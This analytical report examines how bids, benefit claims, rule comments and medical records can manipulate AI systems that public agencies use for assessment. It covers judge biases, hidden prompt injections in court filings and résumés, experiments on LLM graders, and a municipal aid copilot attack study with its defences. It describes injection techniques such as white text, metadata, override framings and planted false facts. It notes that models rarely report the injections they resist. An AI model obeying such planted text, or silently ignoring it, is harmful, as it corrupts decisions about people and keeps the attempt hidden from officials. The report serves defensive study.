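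Newer models penalise several such cues more heavily. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had LLM judges choose the better of two answers, then altered one answer or added a remark about it. With the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a remark that most people preferred the worse answer changed 1 to 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the request did. Swapping the order of the answers also changed at most 6, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that the order effects in Suttle and Lillis's trials may be smaller on current models, although choosing between two answers to an ordinary question is easier than deciding an appeal that divided the court.

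Other changes counted against an answer. When the researchers added an invented citation to the better answer, the share of verdicts in its favour fell by 32 to 39 percentage points. Padding it with redundant sentences lowered the share by 10 to 19 points. Rewriting it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the share by 55 to 77 points, even though the rewriting was supposed to leave the content unchanged. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the older LLM used for the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and that some of the citations were implausible, so a judge could reasonably have discounted them.

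If the penalty for tone carries over to official files, it would hurt people who are not gaming the system. A claimant who has just lost a job may well write in an angry or fearful tone, which a representative would know to remove. The tone tests used mathematics and science questions, where emotion is out of place, so the penalty could be smaller for a personal account. An agency could test this by giving its model calm and distressed versions of the same claim.

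Cheaper systems did worse on some of these tests. Lukassen and colleagues also tried eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The typical LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much to run, so an agency with hundreds of thousands of files has reason to consider typed decision models. But the false claim of majority support changed up to 27 in 100 of their verdicts, and swapping the order changed up to 24. Two of these models were built on Qwen3.8-27B, and they changed 26 and 27 verdicts in response to the majority claim, compared with only 6 when Qwen3.8-27B served as an ordinary LLM judge.

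Removing flattery and false authority from submissions would not remove the effect of framing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on models that assess answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A filter could look for stock appeals, but it could hardly remove every explanation, because agencies ask for them.

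### A preference for LLM-written text

A submission may also gain an advantage because an LLM wrote it. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked LLMs to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by an LLM. Both descriptions referred to the same item, so only the text could affect the choice. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results of the study's later published version from its raw counts and found that five LLMs chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

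The evidence of bias is weaker for papers. In the 2024 version, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time, while seven of the eight LLMs chose them 70% to 82% of the time. So GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison was small and relied on research assistants.

Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favour their own writing. A model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its general preferences and the text's general appeal would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. A bidder could therefore benefit from drafting with any capable model, without finding out which one the agency uses. The models in this analysis date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business.

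Studies found similar patterns in other kinds of writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people rated stories by humans and LLMs about equally on most measures, while an LLM judge strongly favoured the LLM stories. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that LLM judges preferred LLM-written summaries to human ones, even when the LLM summaries came from a smaller model. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), compared with human experts, LLMs scored their own feedback to students higher and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

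None of these studies used bids or benefit claims, but the pattern appears in enough kinds of text that an agency should test for it. If cheap drafting tools led most applicants to use an LLM, the preference would still do harm, mainly by penalising those who write for themselves, such as a claimant who fills in a form by hand.

### When opponents expose omissions

A party can also persuade by leaving out unfavourable facts. Economists model this as a disclosure game, in which the party can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sceptical decision-maker may learn all the facts even without an opponent to reveal them.

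Suppose a bidder's record on past contracts is worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points, all equally likely, and the bidder can either show it or stay silent. If every bidder stayed silent, the official would assume the average, 30, so bidders with 40 or 50 would do better to show their records. The average among silent bidders would then be 20, so a bidder with 30 would disclose too. That would lower the average to 15, and a bidder with 20 would also disclose. Only bidders with 10 would stay silent, so the official could infer that a silent bidder has the worst record.

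This reasoning works only if the official knows that the record exists and counts its absence against the party who submitted the file. A model instructed only to summarise a file may not account for a missing record, because a summary covers what is in the file. A checklist of expected documents can restore some scepticism. In benefits cases, however, scepticism can harm honest people. A claimant may have no specialist's report because she could not afford the appointment, and the file alone does not show whether she has no report or is withholding one. Officials can avoid having to guess by obtaining records directly from hospitals.

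Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), asked when competition between parties can replace this scepticism. They found that even a naive decision-maker, who takes the evidence at face value and ignores what is missing, can reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that, whenever the decision-maker is about to go wrong, some party prefers the correct decision and has the evidence to prove it. Having many parties is not enough if they all want to hide the same fact.

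A disputed unemployment claim comes close to meeting this condition. If the claimant leaves out a warning she received, the employer has a reason to produce it, and she has a reason to produce the safety complaint that the employer left out. This protection disappears if the employer does not respond or the claimant cannot find her evidence, and it covers only facts that someone can prove. In Suttle and Lillis's main trials, the more skilled advocate won more often even though both sides argued. A disability claim usually has no opposing party, so the agency has to look for missing evidence itself, including evidence that would help the claimant.

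Bidders cannot see one another's proposals during the evaluation, so they can expose a rival's omissions only after the award, if at all. Until then, the agency has to rely on its own scepticism. A bidder that chooses its own three examples can leave out a failed project without the omission showing. To guard against this, the agency can, for example, require every bidder to list all its contracts from the past five years and check the list against the agency's records.

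Opposing sides in a rulemaking can usually read one another's comments. If a trade association exaggerates the cost of a safety rule, a consumer group with better figures can correct it. But if only the regulated firms know the true cost and all of them benefit from overstating it, nobody has both the evidence and the motive to correct them, however many comments arrive. A comment filed on the last day also leaves opponents no chance to answer unless the agency allows replies. Even a good rebuttal helps only if the reader connects it with the claim it answers. If a tool only labels each comment separately as supporting or opposing the rule, officials would have to make that connection themselves.

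## Hidden instructions in submitted documents

The techniques described so far give an AI system something to consider, such as a fact, an argument or a compliment. Prompt injection is an attempt to change the system's task, so that a model told to assess a bid praises it regardless of its content.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Conventional software usually keeps commands apart from data. If someone types "delete" in the surname field of a benefits form, the database stores the word as text. An LLM, however, reads the agency's instructions and the submission as a single text, and it is trained to follow instructions in ordinary language. If a sentence in an attachment resembles an instruction, it can therefore affect the output much as the agency's own instructions do.

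Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in a document. This priority is only a learned tendency, though, and attacks can override it (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025, *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*). How often attacks succeed depends on the model, and sometimes on the length and position of the injected text.

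Injections also differ in how they address the model. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes some that simply demand a result, others that tell the model to disregard its instructions, and others that falsely state that the assessment is already over. Researchers have also used automated searches to find strings that steer a particular model, and these often look meaningless to people.

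### How a file can differ from the page

A PDF stores text along with details such as its colour, size and position. A viewer uses those details to display the page, but text-extraction software generally keeps the characters and ignores how they look. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for a Brazilian bar association, suggests checking for hidden text by copying everything in a PDF and pasting it into a plain text editor. Words that were white on a white background, too small to notice or outside the visible page will then look like the rest. CNJ (2026), a technical note from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, also lists comments and file metadata as possible hiding places.

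Optical character recognition (OCR) works from a picture of the page, so it misses text that the picture does not show. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* describes a legal assistant the company sells that processes every Word and PDF file this way. But Sagin notes that when a PDF contains stored text, most systems copy that text instead. OCR also does not protect against an instruction in ordinary type on page 700 of a medical file, which an official could see but will probably never reach.

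The risk depends partly on how a document is submitted. A bid uploaded as a PDF can contain hidden white text, but a claim form sent by post cannot, because the scanner captures only what is visible on the printed page. If the agency keeps only the text extracted from the PDF, it will have no way to distinguish the hidden words from the visible ones.

### The Brazilian and Connecticut cases

The best-documented attempts against public bodies involve courts. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on a worker's claim for R$842,500. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction in white text for any AI system to respond to the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The instruction seems aimed at AI used by the employer's lawyers, who would normally write the response, but the judge concluded that it was also meant for the court's own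 AI.

The employer never filed a defence, so the text could not have weakened one. The judge upheld part of the worker's claim but fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250 ($16,000). According to the ruling, which Sagin quotes, the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the text, whether or not it had any effect.

Accounts differ on who discovered the hidden text. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, credits Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, and cites a news report that it raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Sagin credits the judge. Both may be right, since the judge could have responded to an alert by changing the font colour to reveal the words.

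A Connecticut judge found hidden instructions in a motion without any help from AI. Matthew Elliott, who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, had asked for a default against the company, and the court's chief clerk had refused. His next motion, filed on 24 July 2026, contained instructions in tiny white text, repeated several times, for AI systems to agree with him and work towards reversing the refusal. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the file on paper.

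Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him against hiding text. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts that Elliott then hid more, including a greeting and a link to a video on the morning of the hearing. He said he had been auditing the court to see whether anyone read his filings, because some earlier orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and that the later messages were a joke.

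Spader did not find this credible. In his ruling of 6 August, quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, which also prevents him from hiding text from people while showing it to software. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side cannot answer. He does not use AI to review filings, so the text did not affect any ruling.

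More cases have followed in Brazil. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused to suspend the fine. In July, Galileu detected a hidden instruction in a filing in Bahia, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). By 1 October, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for a command that targeted the court's own AI systems, according to Band's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/1 em R$ 5 mil*. The lawyer's client was accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

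These cases show that people try prompt injection against public bodies, but the Parauapebas and Connecticut texts did not change any decision. Detected attempts are also a skewed sample, because a successful one might never be discovered.

The reports on these cases document no hidden instructions in a bid, a benefit claim or a comment on a proposed rule. That is weak evidence that none exist, because hidden text is more likely to come to light in court, where rulings are published and each side reads what the other files. Bids and benefit files are mostly confidential, and an agency that found hidden text might reject the submission without telling anyone. Techdirt quotes an earlier warning from a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, that invisible instructions could bias a summary, skew a compliance check or influence how a system sorts cases. Agencies also use AI for these tasks, so they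 face much the same risks.

### How common hidden text is in résumés

The only large count of hidden instructions in submitted documents comes from hiring. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company. Of these, 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 from employers' application systems between July 2019 and December 2025. Their detector first searched for text that a person could hardly see, such as text that was tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. An LLM then classified the text as either a deliberate attempt at manipulation or a harmless leftover, such as part of a template.

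The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1% of the total. An estimated 86.1% of flagged files contained a manipulation attempt, based on manual checks of the candidate-matching set alone. If that rate holds for both sets, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contained one, or 0.9% of all résumés.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but that is true only if the detector missed more cases than it flagged by mistake. It did miss some, since a second detector found 41 others among 62,029 résumés. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among such files. The true overall rate could therefore be well above 1%.

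In over 90% of flagged résumés, the hidden text was professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but it works by adding claims, true or false, for the software to match. By their percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly 7 in every 10,000, contained a hidden instruction. All of these instructions were in readable language rather than the machine-optimised strings that researchers have developed.

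The practice also predates LLM screening. In the older set, the flagged share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were probably trying to game keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The study's abstract mentions a noticeable recent increase, which matches the estimated number of such résumés in the candidate-matching product but not their share. Hidden instructions may still be spreading, since they made up 9.5% of flagged files in the newer set, compared with 4.3% in the older one.

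An agency cannot use these figures to predict how many bids or claims contain hidden text. A job applicant can send the same résumé to a hundred employers and risks little more than rejection. A bidder files far fewer documents, with more money at stake, and may lose future business if caught. Many claimants use fixed forms or rely on hospital records they cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

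The study shows that ordinary people hide text in documents without technical skill. If public filings follow the same pattern, an agency that searches only for commands will miss most of what people hide. A few cases could also matter more in procurement than in hiring, because one manipulated file among five bids may decide who wins the contract.

### Which models follow the instructions

Controlled experiments can measure how much an injection changes the output, which the résumé study could not. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School report published in April, tested LLMs as graders on 72 student papers and 72 longer professional research papers. Each model scored the papers from 0 to 10, using a rubric that kept ordinary scores near the middle so that any inflation would show.

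The researchers prepared seven versions of each paper. One had no injection, and the other six contained a demand for full marks, written as either a sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded every version ten times. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings and the smaller, older GPT-4o mini.

Across the three leading model families, injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Pro was less resistant. A long injection at the beginning or middle of the professional papers raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, although the same text at the end had no effect. Injections raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and a long injection at the end raised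 them most.

An agency therefore cannot assume that one test covers every model or that checking only the last page is enough. A cheap model that sorts files could be vulnerable to hidden instructions even if a stronger model writes the summary.

A model that resists an injection will not necessarily report it. The leading models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. An official who saw a fair score would not learn that the bidder had tried to manipulate it. Wanjura and colleagues used only simple injections in plain text, so a more sophisticated attack might have worked better. But developers have since released newer models, which may be more resistant.

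Theocharopoulos and colleagues tested a much weaker model, Llama 3, which is open-weight and ran on a laptop, and it failed almost completely. They asked it to score 484 papers accepted by ICML, a major machine-learning conference, out of ten and to recommend accepting or rejecting each one. They then added white text to the first page of each paper telling the model to reject it, and repeated the test in four languages.

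| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score | Papers with a changed decision | Papers with a harsher decision | Papers that went from accepted to not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 52.3% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 51.9% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 18.4% |

The last column shows shares of all 484 papers, including those the model had not originally accepted. The share that lost acceptance must therefore be higher among the papers it had accepted.

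Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Arabic text had little effect because developers train models mostly to follow instructions in English. It still changed 37% of the decisions, and nearly as many became more lenient as became harsher. The model ran at a setting meant to give the same answer each time, so the added text probably caused most of these changes. An instruction may therefore make a model's decisions less reliable even when the model does not follow it. A public body that accepts documents in several languages would need to test its system in each of them.

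These conditions favored the attacker. The model read only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, so the hidden text made up a larger part of its input than it would in a full case file. The experiment also used a single small model, and the Wharton results suggest that stronger models would resist far better. Still, an agency that chose a small open-weight model could see results closer to the Llama result.

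The instruction in the experiment was to reject the paper, an outcome no author would want. Such an instruction makes more sense when opposing parties submit documents to the same file. In a disputed unemployment claim, for instance, a hidden instruction in the employer's reply could affect how a model treats the worker's account. The Parauapebas lawyers similarly tried to weaken the employer's defence in their case.

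### When many candidates inject

An injection's value also depends on how many competitors use one. In their experiment with invented résumés, Baxi and colleagues tested an explicit instruction as well as the general praise described earlier. When one of ten equally experienced candidates added the instruction, that candidate's résumé rose an average of 4.1 places under DeepSeek-V3.2, about the same as with praise. Under GPT-4o-mini, it rose 2.4 places, compared with 0.6 for praise. A test of praise alone would have made GPT-4o-mini look much safer than it was.

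The instruction also worked in the pools where half the candidates had less experience. It raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places when DeepSeek did the ranking and 2.6 places when GPT-4o-mini did. If DeepSeek would otherwise have ranked candidates by experience, the less experienced ones would have averaged eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 places would put one of them at or near the top.

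As with praise, the benefit shrinks as more candidates inject, because they compete for the same places. Suppose k of ten equally good candidates inject, and the model always ranks them above the rest. They share the top k places, with an average rank of (k + 1)/2. Without any injection their average would be 5.5, so their average gain is

(k + 1)/2 subtracted from 5.5, or (10 − k)/2 places.

If a model always ranked injectors first, a lone injector among ten candidates would gain 4.5 places on average, close to the 4.1 measured under DeepSeek. The average gain would fall to one place with eight injectors and to zero with ten. Candidates who don't inject would lose half a place for each competitor who does, or four places when eight inject. The gains measured under DeepSeek fell faster than this as the number of injectors rose, which suggests that the model did not always put injectors first.

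If hidden text is as rare as in the résumé study, most people who use it would face no competitors doing the same. At a rate of 1%, someone who hides text in their submission to a random pool of ten would be the only one doing so about 91% of the time. Competition would therefore do little to discourage the first people to try it.

This levelling effect applies to rankings. Bidders compete for one contract, so if they all inject equally effective text, none gains an advantage, although the ranking may then reflect the quality of their bids less accurately. But the agency judges each disability claim against a fixed standard. If an injection can push one claim over the threshold, it can do so for every claimant who uses it, and wrongful grants increase as more claimants use it.

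## False facts that reach the case summary

An applicant can get a false fact into an AI summary without giving the model any instruction. Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to young people who earn less than €24,000 a year. An applicant truthfully enters €31,000 on the form but attaches a letter that mentions an income of €22,500. A model that summarises the file may use the figure from the letter, and the official who reads the summary then sees an income below the limit.

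The right figure is still on the form, but officials may not see it, because a summary is meant to spare them from opening every document. The trick may also be safer than lying on the form, since an agency is most likely to check the form's figures against tax records. Unlike a prompt injection, the letter does not change the model's task. The model still writes the summary the agency asked for, but takes a value from the wrong source. An ordinary summary does not show the provenance of its values, meaning where each one came from, such as an official record or an applicant's attachment.

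### The municipal aid experiment

Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, measured how often this and more direct attacks work. They built a document-processing assistant around three real aid schemes from a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young applicants (six eligibility criteria), a digitalisation grant for small businesses (five) and emergency social aid (three). The assistant summarised each file, extracted data, chose where to send the file and filled in a checklist with a proposed eligibility decision. In a live system, an official would then decide. According to the study, Red.es has a similar arrangement in one of its grant programmes, where AI summarises each technical report and checks its coherence before an official validates it.

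The researchers assumed that the attacker was a member of the public who controlled only what they submitted. They started with files that failed the eligibility rules, left the official form values intact and planted material with one of six aims. They used five delivery routes: free text, structured fields, the body of an attachment, table cells, and hidden text or metadata. Each combination of aim and route had five variants, including direct commands, false claims of authority and legitimate-sounding pretexts. They ran the resulting 150 attacks under five defence conditions on four small commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small), for a total of 3,000 runs. Another 1,000 runs used honest files to measure the defences' side effects.

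One condition had no defence. Datamarking inserted markers throughout the applicant's text to mark it as untrusted. Delimiting enclosed that text and added an instruction to give the agency's instructions priority over it. A guardrail, here a simple set of rules, screened the text for injected commands before the model received it. The last condition combined all three.

The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that changed the output as the attacker intended. Each figure in the first six rows comes from 100 runs.

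| Aim of the attack | No defence | Datamarking | Delimiting | Guardrail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified proposal to approve | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Requirements falsely marked as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| False case summary | 8% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| File sent to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Disclosure of internal rules | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
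| False payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| All attacks | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

The bottom row shows that combining the defences reduced successful attacks from 95 in 600 to 14, but nearly all of the improvement came from misrouting, disclosure and payment details, where successes fell from 81 to 2. An ineligible applicant who just wants the money would have more reason to try the other three aims, where successes fell only from 14 to 12. The researchers' example of misrouting, an order to archive the file as a duplicate, would hurt the applicant, so it makes more sense as an attack by someone else who can get a document into the file.

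Attacks succeeded more often in visible text than in hidden text. The success rate was 12.5% in free text and 11.5% in the body of an attachment, but 4.7% in hidden text or metadata. The test may understate the danger of hidden text because the researchers didn't use real PDFs. They gave the models each attachment as a record with separate entries for its content, hidden text and metadata, whereas software that extracts text from a PDF may mix hidden words with the rest. Even so, the results suggest that an agency should not limit its checks to hidden text.

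Attack success rates also varied by model, from 1.9% for the most resistant to 15.1% for the least resistant, averaged over all defence conditions. Cisneros-González and colleagues add that even the most resistant model had no special protection against false facts.

### What the defences cost honest applicants

The assistant also made mistakes on honest files. The researchers counted an output as correct only if the eligibility proposal, every criterion and every entry on the document checklist were right. By this standard, the assistant got 80.5% of honest files right with no defence. The guardrail did not change that figure, and delimiting lowered it to 78.0%. Datamarking, alone or in the combination, lowered it to 59.0%, apparently because the markers made ordinary text harder for the models to process.

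Whether the combined defence is worth the extra mistakes in honest files depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of files contain an attack, about the rate of hidden text in the résumé study, and that attacks succeed as often as they did here. Among 1,000 files, about 0.5 attacks would get past the guardrail alone and about 0.2 past the combined defence. The combined defence would thus stop about 0.3 more attacks but cause mistakes in about 213 more honest files. The guardrail alone looks like the better choice unless attacks are far more common or a single successful attack would be disastrous.

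This measure of accuracy leaves out the summary, so the study cannot show how often an honest applicant's summary contains a false value.

### The provenance gap

The guardrail reduced misrouting from 38% to 2% because a command, unlike a false income, stands out in an application for aid. The researchers read the successful summary attacks and found that most had replaced a number, such as the declared income or how long the applicant had been registered, with one that met the rules. Commands to change the record tended to fail, or the summary mentioned the discrepancy. A false statement therefore seems to work better than a command for producing a false summary.

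Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a provenance gap. Their defences mark or screen the applicant's text, but none checks whether a value in the summary came from the official form or from an attachment. They are right to present this as a hypothesis. It rests mainly on 30 successful summary attacks out of 500, and an LLM judge helped decide which attacks succeeded. In a sample of 300 runs, that judge agreed well with people overall (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But it tended to overcount falsified summaries, including some that described the record faithfully. These mistakes would look like attacks that no defence can stop, so they could explain part of the flat result.

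They probably don't explain all of it. If the guardrail had reduced false summaries as sharply as it reduced misrouting, fewer than one attack in 100 would have succeeded, rather than eight. The researchers found that only a minority of the counted successes were mistakes. False claims that requirements had been met also stayed at 6% or 7% in every condition, although the judge agreed less well with people on those claims. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the defences.

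Evidence from hiring supports this. In one of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined, the hidden text was a professional certification, not a command. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) presents a defence that encloses a candidate's text and tells the model to treat it only as data. He acknowledges that it cannot catch an invented qualification in plain view, because the model already treats the claim as data. Catching one requires someone to check whether the claim is true.

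For the municipal schemes, Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest checking the output as well as the input, though they did not test their ideas. An agency could require a link from each statement in the summary to its source, compare every number with the official fields, or bar the model from using an attachment's value where an official one exists. In the housing example, any of these measures should expose the false €22,500. They would help less where the form has no matching field, as with a claimant's account of how far she can walk.

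The attacks were also fixed in advance. A real applicant who learned that a guardrail removes commands could switch to false facts, so the 2.3% success rate may underestimate how often attacks would succeed against a system that people have had time to study.

### Weighing success by harm

A success rate treats a misdirected file and a stolen payment as equally serious. To separate them, the researchers had the LLM judge rate the harm each successful attack could do if an official acted on the output. The scale runs from 0 for no harm to 4 for fraud or the disclosure of internal rules, with 1 for a procedural error, 2 for a loss of money or trust and 3 for a benefit wrongly granted or refused. The published scores fit this formula:

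weighted score = success rate × average harm ÷ 4.

Dividing by 4 means an attack that always does the worst harm keeps its full success rate. Across all five defence conditions, misrouting succeeded 20.2% of the time with an average harm of 1, so it scores 20.2 × 1/4 = 5.1. False payment details succeeded 11.4% of the time with an average harm of 4, so they score 11.4 × 4/4 = 11.4. Disclosure of internal rules scores 10.0 and unjustified approval 0.75. Misrouting succeeded most often, but its weighted score is less than half that of false payment details.

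The formula counts fraud as four times as harmful as a procedural error, which is arbitrary. But payment fraud ranks above misrouting as long as it is at least 1.8 times as harmful.

Some of the ratings are debatable. The assistant's output goes to an official, so disclosing internal rules helps an applicant only if she later sees that output, for instance in a copy of her file. Misrouting may deserve more than a 1 when the file is an emergency aid request, since a family could go without help until someone finds it. No officials took part in the experiment, so the scores measure possible harm, not how often officials would have acted on a false summary.

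### When AI writes the medical record

Checking a summary against the official record helps only if the record is right. In a disability claim, the most trusted part of the record is the medical evidence, and AI now drafts much of it. An AI scribe is software that listens to an appointment and writes the clinical note for the doctor to review and sign. In slides that appear with Kawamoto's *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI* (2026), Vincent Liu of the health system Kaiser Permanente says that about two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic's record software have AI scribes. Kaiser has used them in more than 20 million appointments.

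SSA sponsored a workshop on the subject at the National Academies in April 2026. The agency wanted to know, among other things, how to identify records that AI had created or manipulated and how people might use AI for disability fraud. The speakers gave their own views, which the National Academies do not necessarily endorse. Much of their material described individual cases and did not measure how often medical evidence is wrong.

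### Honest errors

Most of the problems the speakers described involved no intent to deceive. In slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco, described a decision to take a patient off tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote in its note to continue the drug. Another speaker, Jodyn Platt, showed a note in which the patient was recorded as having no pain when she lifted her leg to get on or off dozens of vehicles, including a kayak, a tugboat and a funicular.

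An examiner would notice the funicular, but other inventions are harder to spot. David Dorr, whose slides appear with Flanders's *Medical Imaging* (2026), warned that AI can add physical examination findings that fit the diagnosis even though nobody performed the examination. This is especially serious for SSA, because clinical signs count as the objective evidence that a disability claim needs. An invented finding in a signed note would look like such evidence, and it would pass a simple provenance check because the note did come from the hospital.

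Errors can also spread when a new AI summary draws on an earlier note and treats its mistake as confirmed history, as emergency physician John Lee has described. If five later notes repeat the mistake, an examiner may see six consistent records that rest on one observation, or none. The repetition could matter in a disability claim because an impairment generally has to last at least 12 months and SSA looks for evidence over time.

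It is unclear how often such errors survive the doctor's review. Liu said that clinicians still review every draft and edit it where appropriate, while Lee described a doctor signing within five seconds between patients. Kawamoto argued that newer models have greatly reduced invented content. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety problems that clinicians in a large US hospital system raised in their feedback on AI scribes. Such feedback can show what goes wrong but not how often, because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

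A more controlled comparison used five standardised primary care cases from the veterans' health system. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports that 30 people rated notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and that the AI notes scored lower. The AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Poor notes aren't necessarily false, but leaving out a symptom can cause a valid claim to be rejected.

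### Selective evidence

AI scribes can also record true facts that a claimant would prefer to leave out. Amanda Brewer, who runs physical therapy clinics in Louisiana, described such a case in slides published with Latz's *AI in Inpatient/Outpatient Rehab Services*. During a session, a patient mentioned that she cared for her grandchildren full time and drove them to football and basketball practice, and the scribe put this in the note. The patient's attorney asked the clinic to remove it because it undermined her disability claim and, in the attorney's view, did not belong in a therapy note. The clinic refused. Brewer said it was the first such request in her 18 years of private practice.

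The disputed sentence was accurate, and deleting it would have hidden evidence that SSA considers when it assesses what a claimant can still do. But the attorney had some reason to worry, because driving children to practice doesn't show that someone can work a full day, and an AI summary might mention the driving without the context. Brewer said there are no clear standards for who may ask for such a deletion.

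Patients can also start selecting what to report before the appointment. Dorr described patients who use chatbots to interpret their symptoms and prepare scripts for requesting particular tests or referrals. This may help patients who struggle to explain an illness, but it could also teach someone which symptoms to emphasise. A scribe would then record the rehearsed account in a note signed by a doctor. SSA's requirement for objective evidence protects only partly against this, because examiners also weigh reported symptoms.

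Choosing among existing records is ordinary advocacy. Brewer also described using AI to prepare for a hearing by searching thousands of pages for the evidence most relevant to a patient's ability to work and identifying gaps and weak points. SSA could not have known about this use of AI from the records it received. Careful representatives have always done the same work, so using AI for it is no reason for suspicion, but an examiner without a comparable tool might miss evidence on the other side.

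Missing evidence may also reflect unequal access to care. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist who spoke in the same session as Flanders, cited research comparing patients with similar symptoms. Those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, received advanced scans at 52% to 67% of the rate of privately insured patients. She recommended that when a patient reports severe symptoms but has few scans, SSA order an examination rather than assume the patient is well.

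### Fabrication

Fabrication means deliberately creating evidence of something that did not happen, such as a report of an appointment that never took place. AI makes this easier because it can produce a convincing note in seconds. The National Academies' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) sets aside time at the workshop to discuss how people might use AI to commit disability fraud. Brewer, Yazdany, Platt and Dorr presented cases of errors, selection and one attempted deletion, but none of a fabricated record. We can infer little from this about how common fabrication is, because these speakers mainly discussed tools that clinicians use.

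The way SSA collects evidence makes forged documents harder to use. The agency requests records from the medical sources that claimants name, rather than requiring claimants to supply them, so a forger would have to get around that request or have help from inside a clinic.

A label saying that AI wrote a note would not show whether the note is honest, because so many hospitals use AI scribes that most labeled records would be genuine. At present, SSA often lacks even that label. Brewer said a note can be largely AI-written with nothing in the record to show it, so SSA cannot tell whether an error came from the clinician or the software. Gichoya noted that the standard format for sending diagnostic reports has no field for AI assistance.

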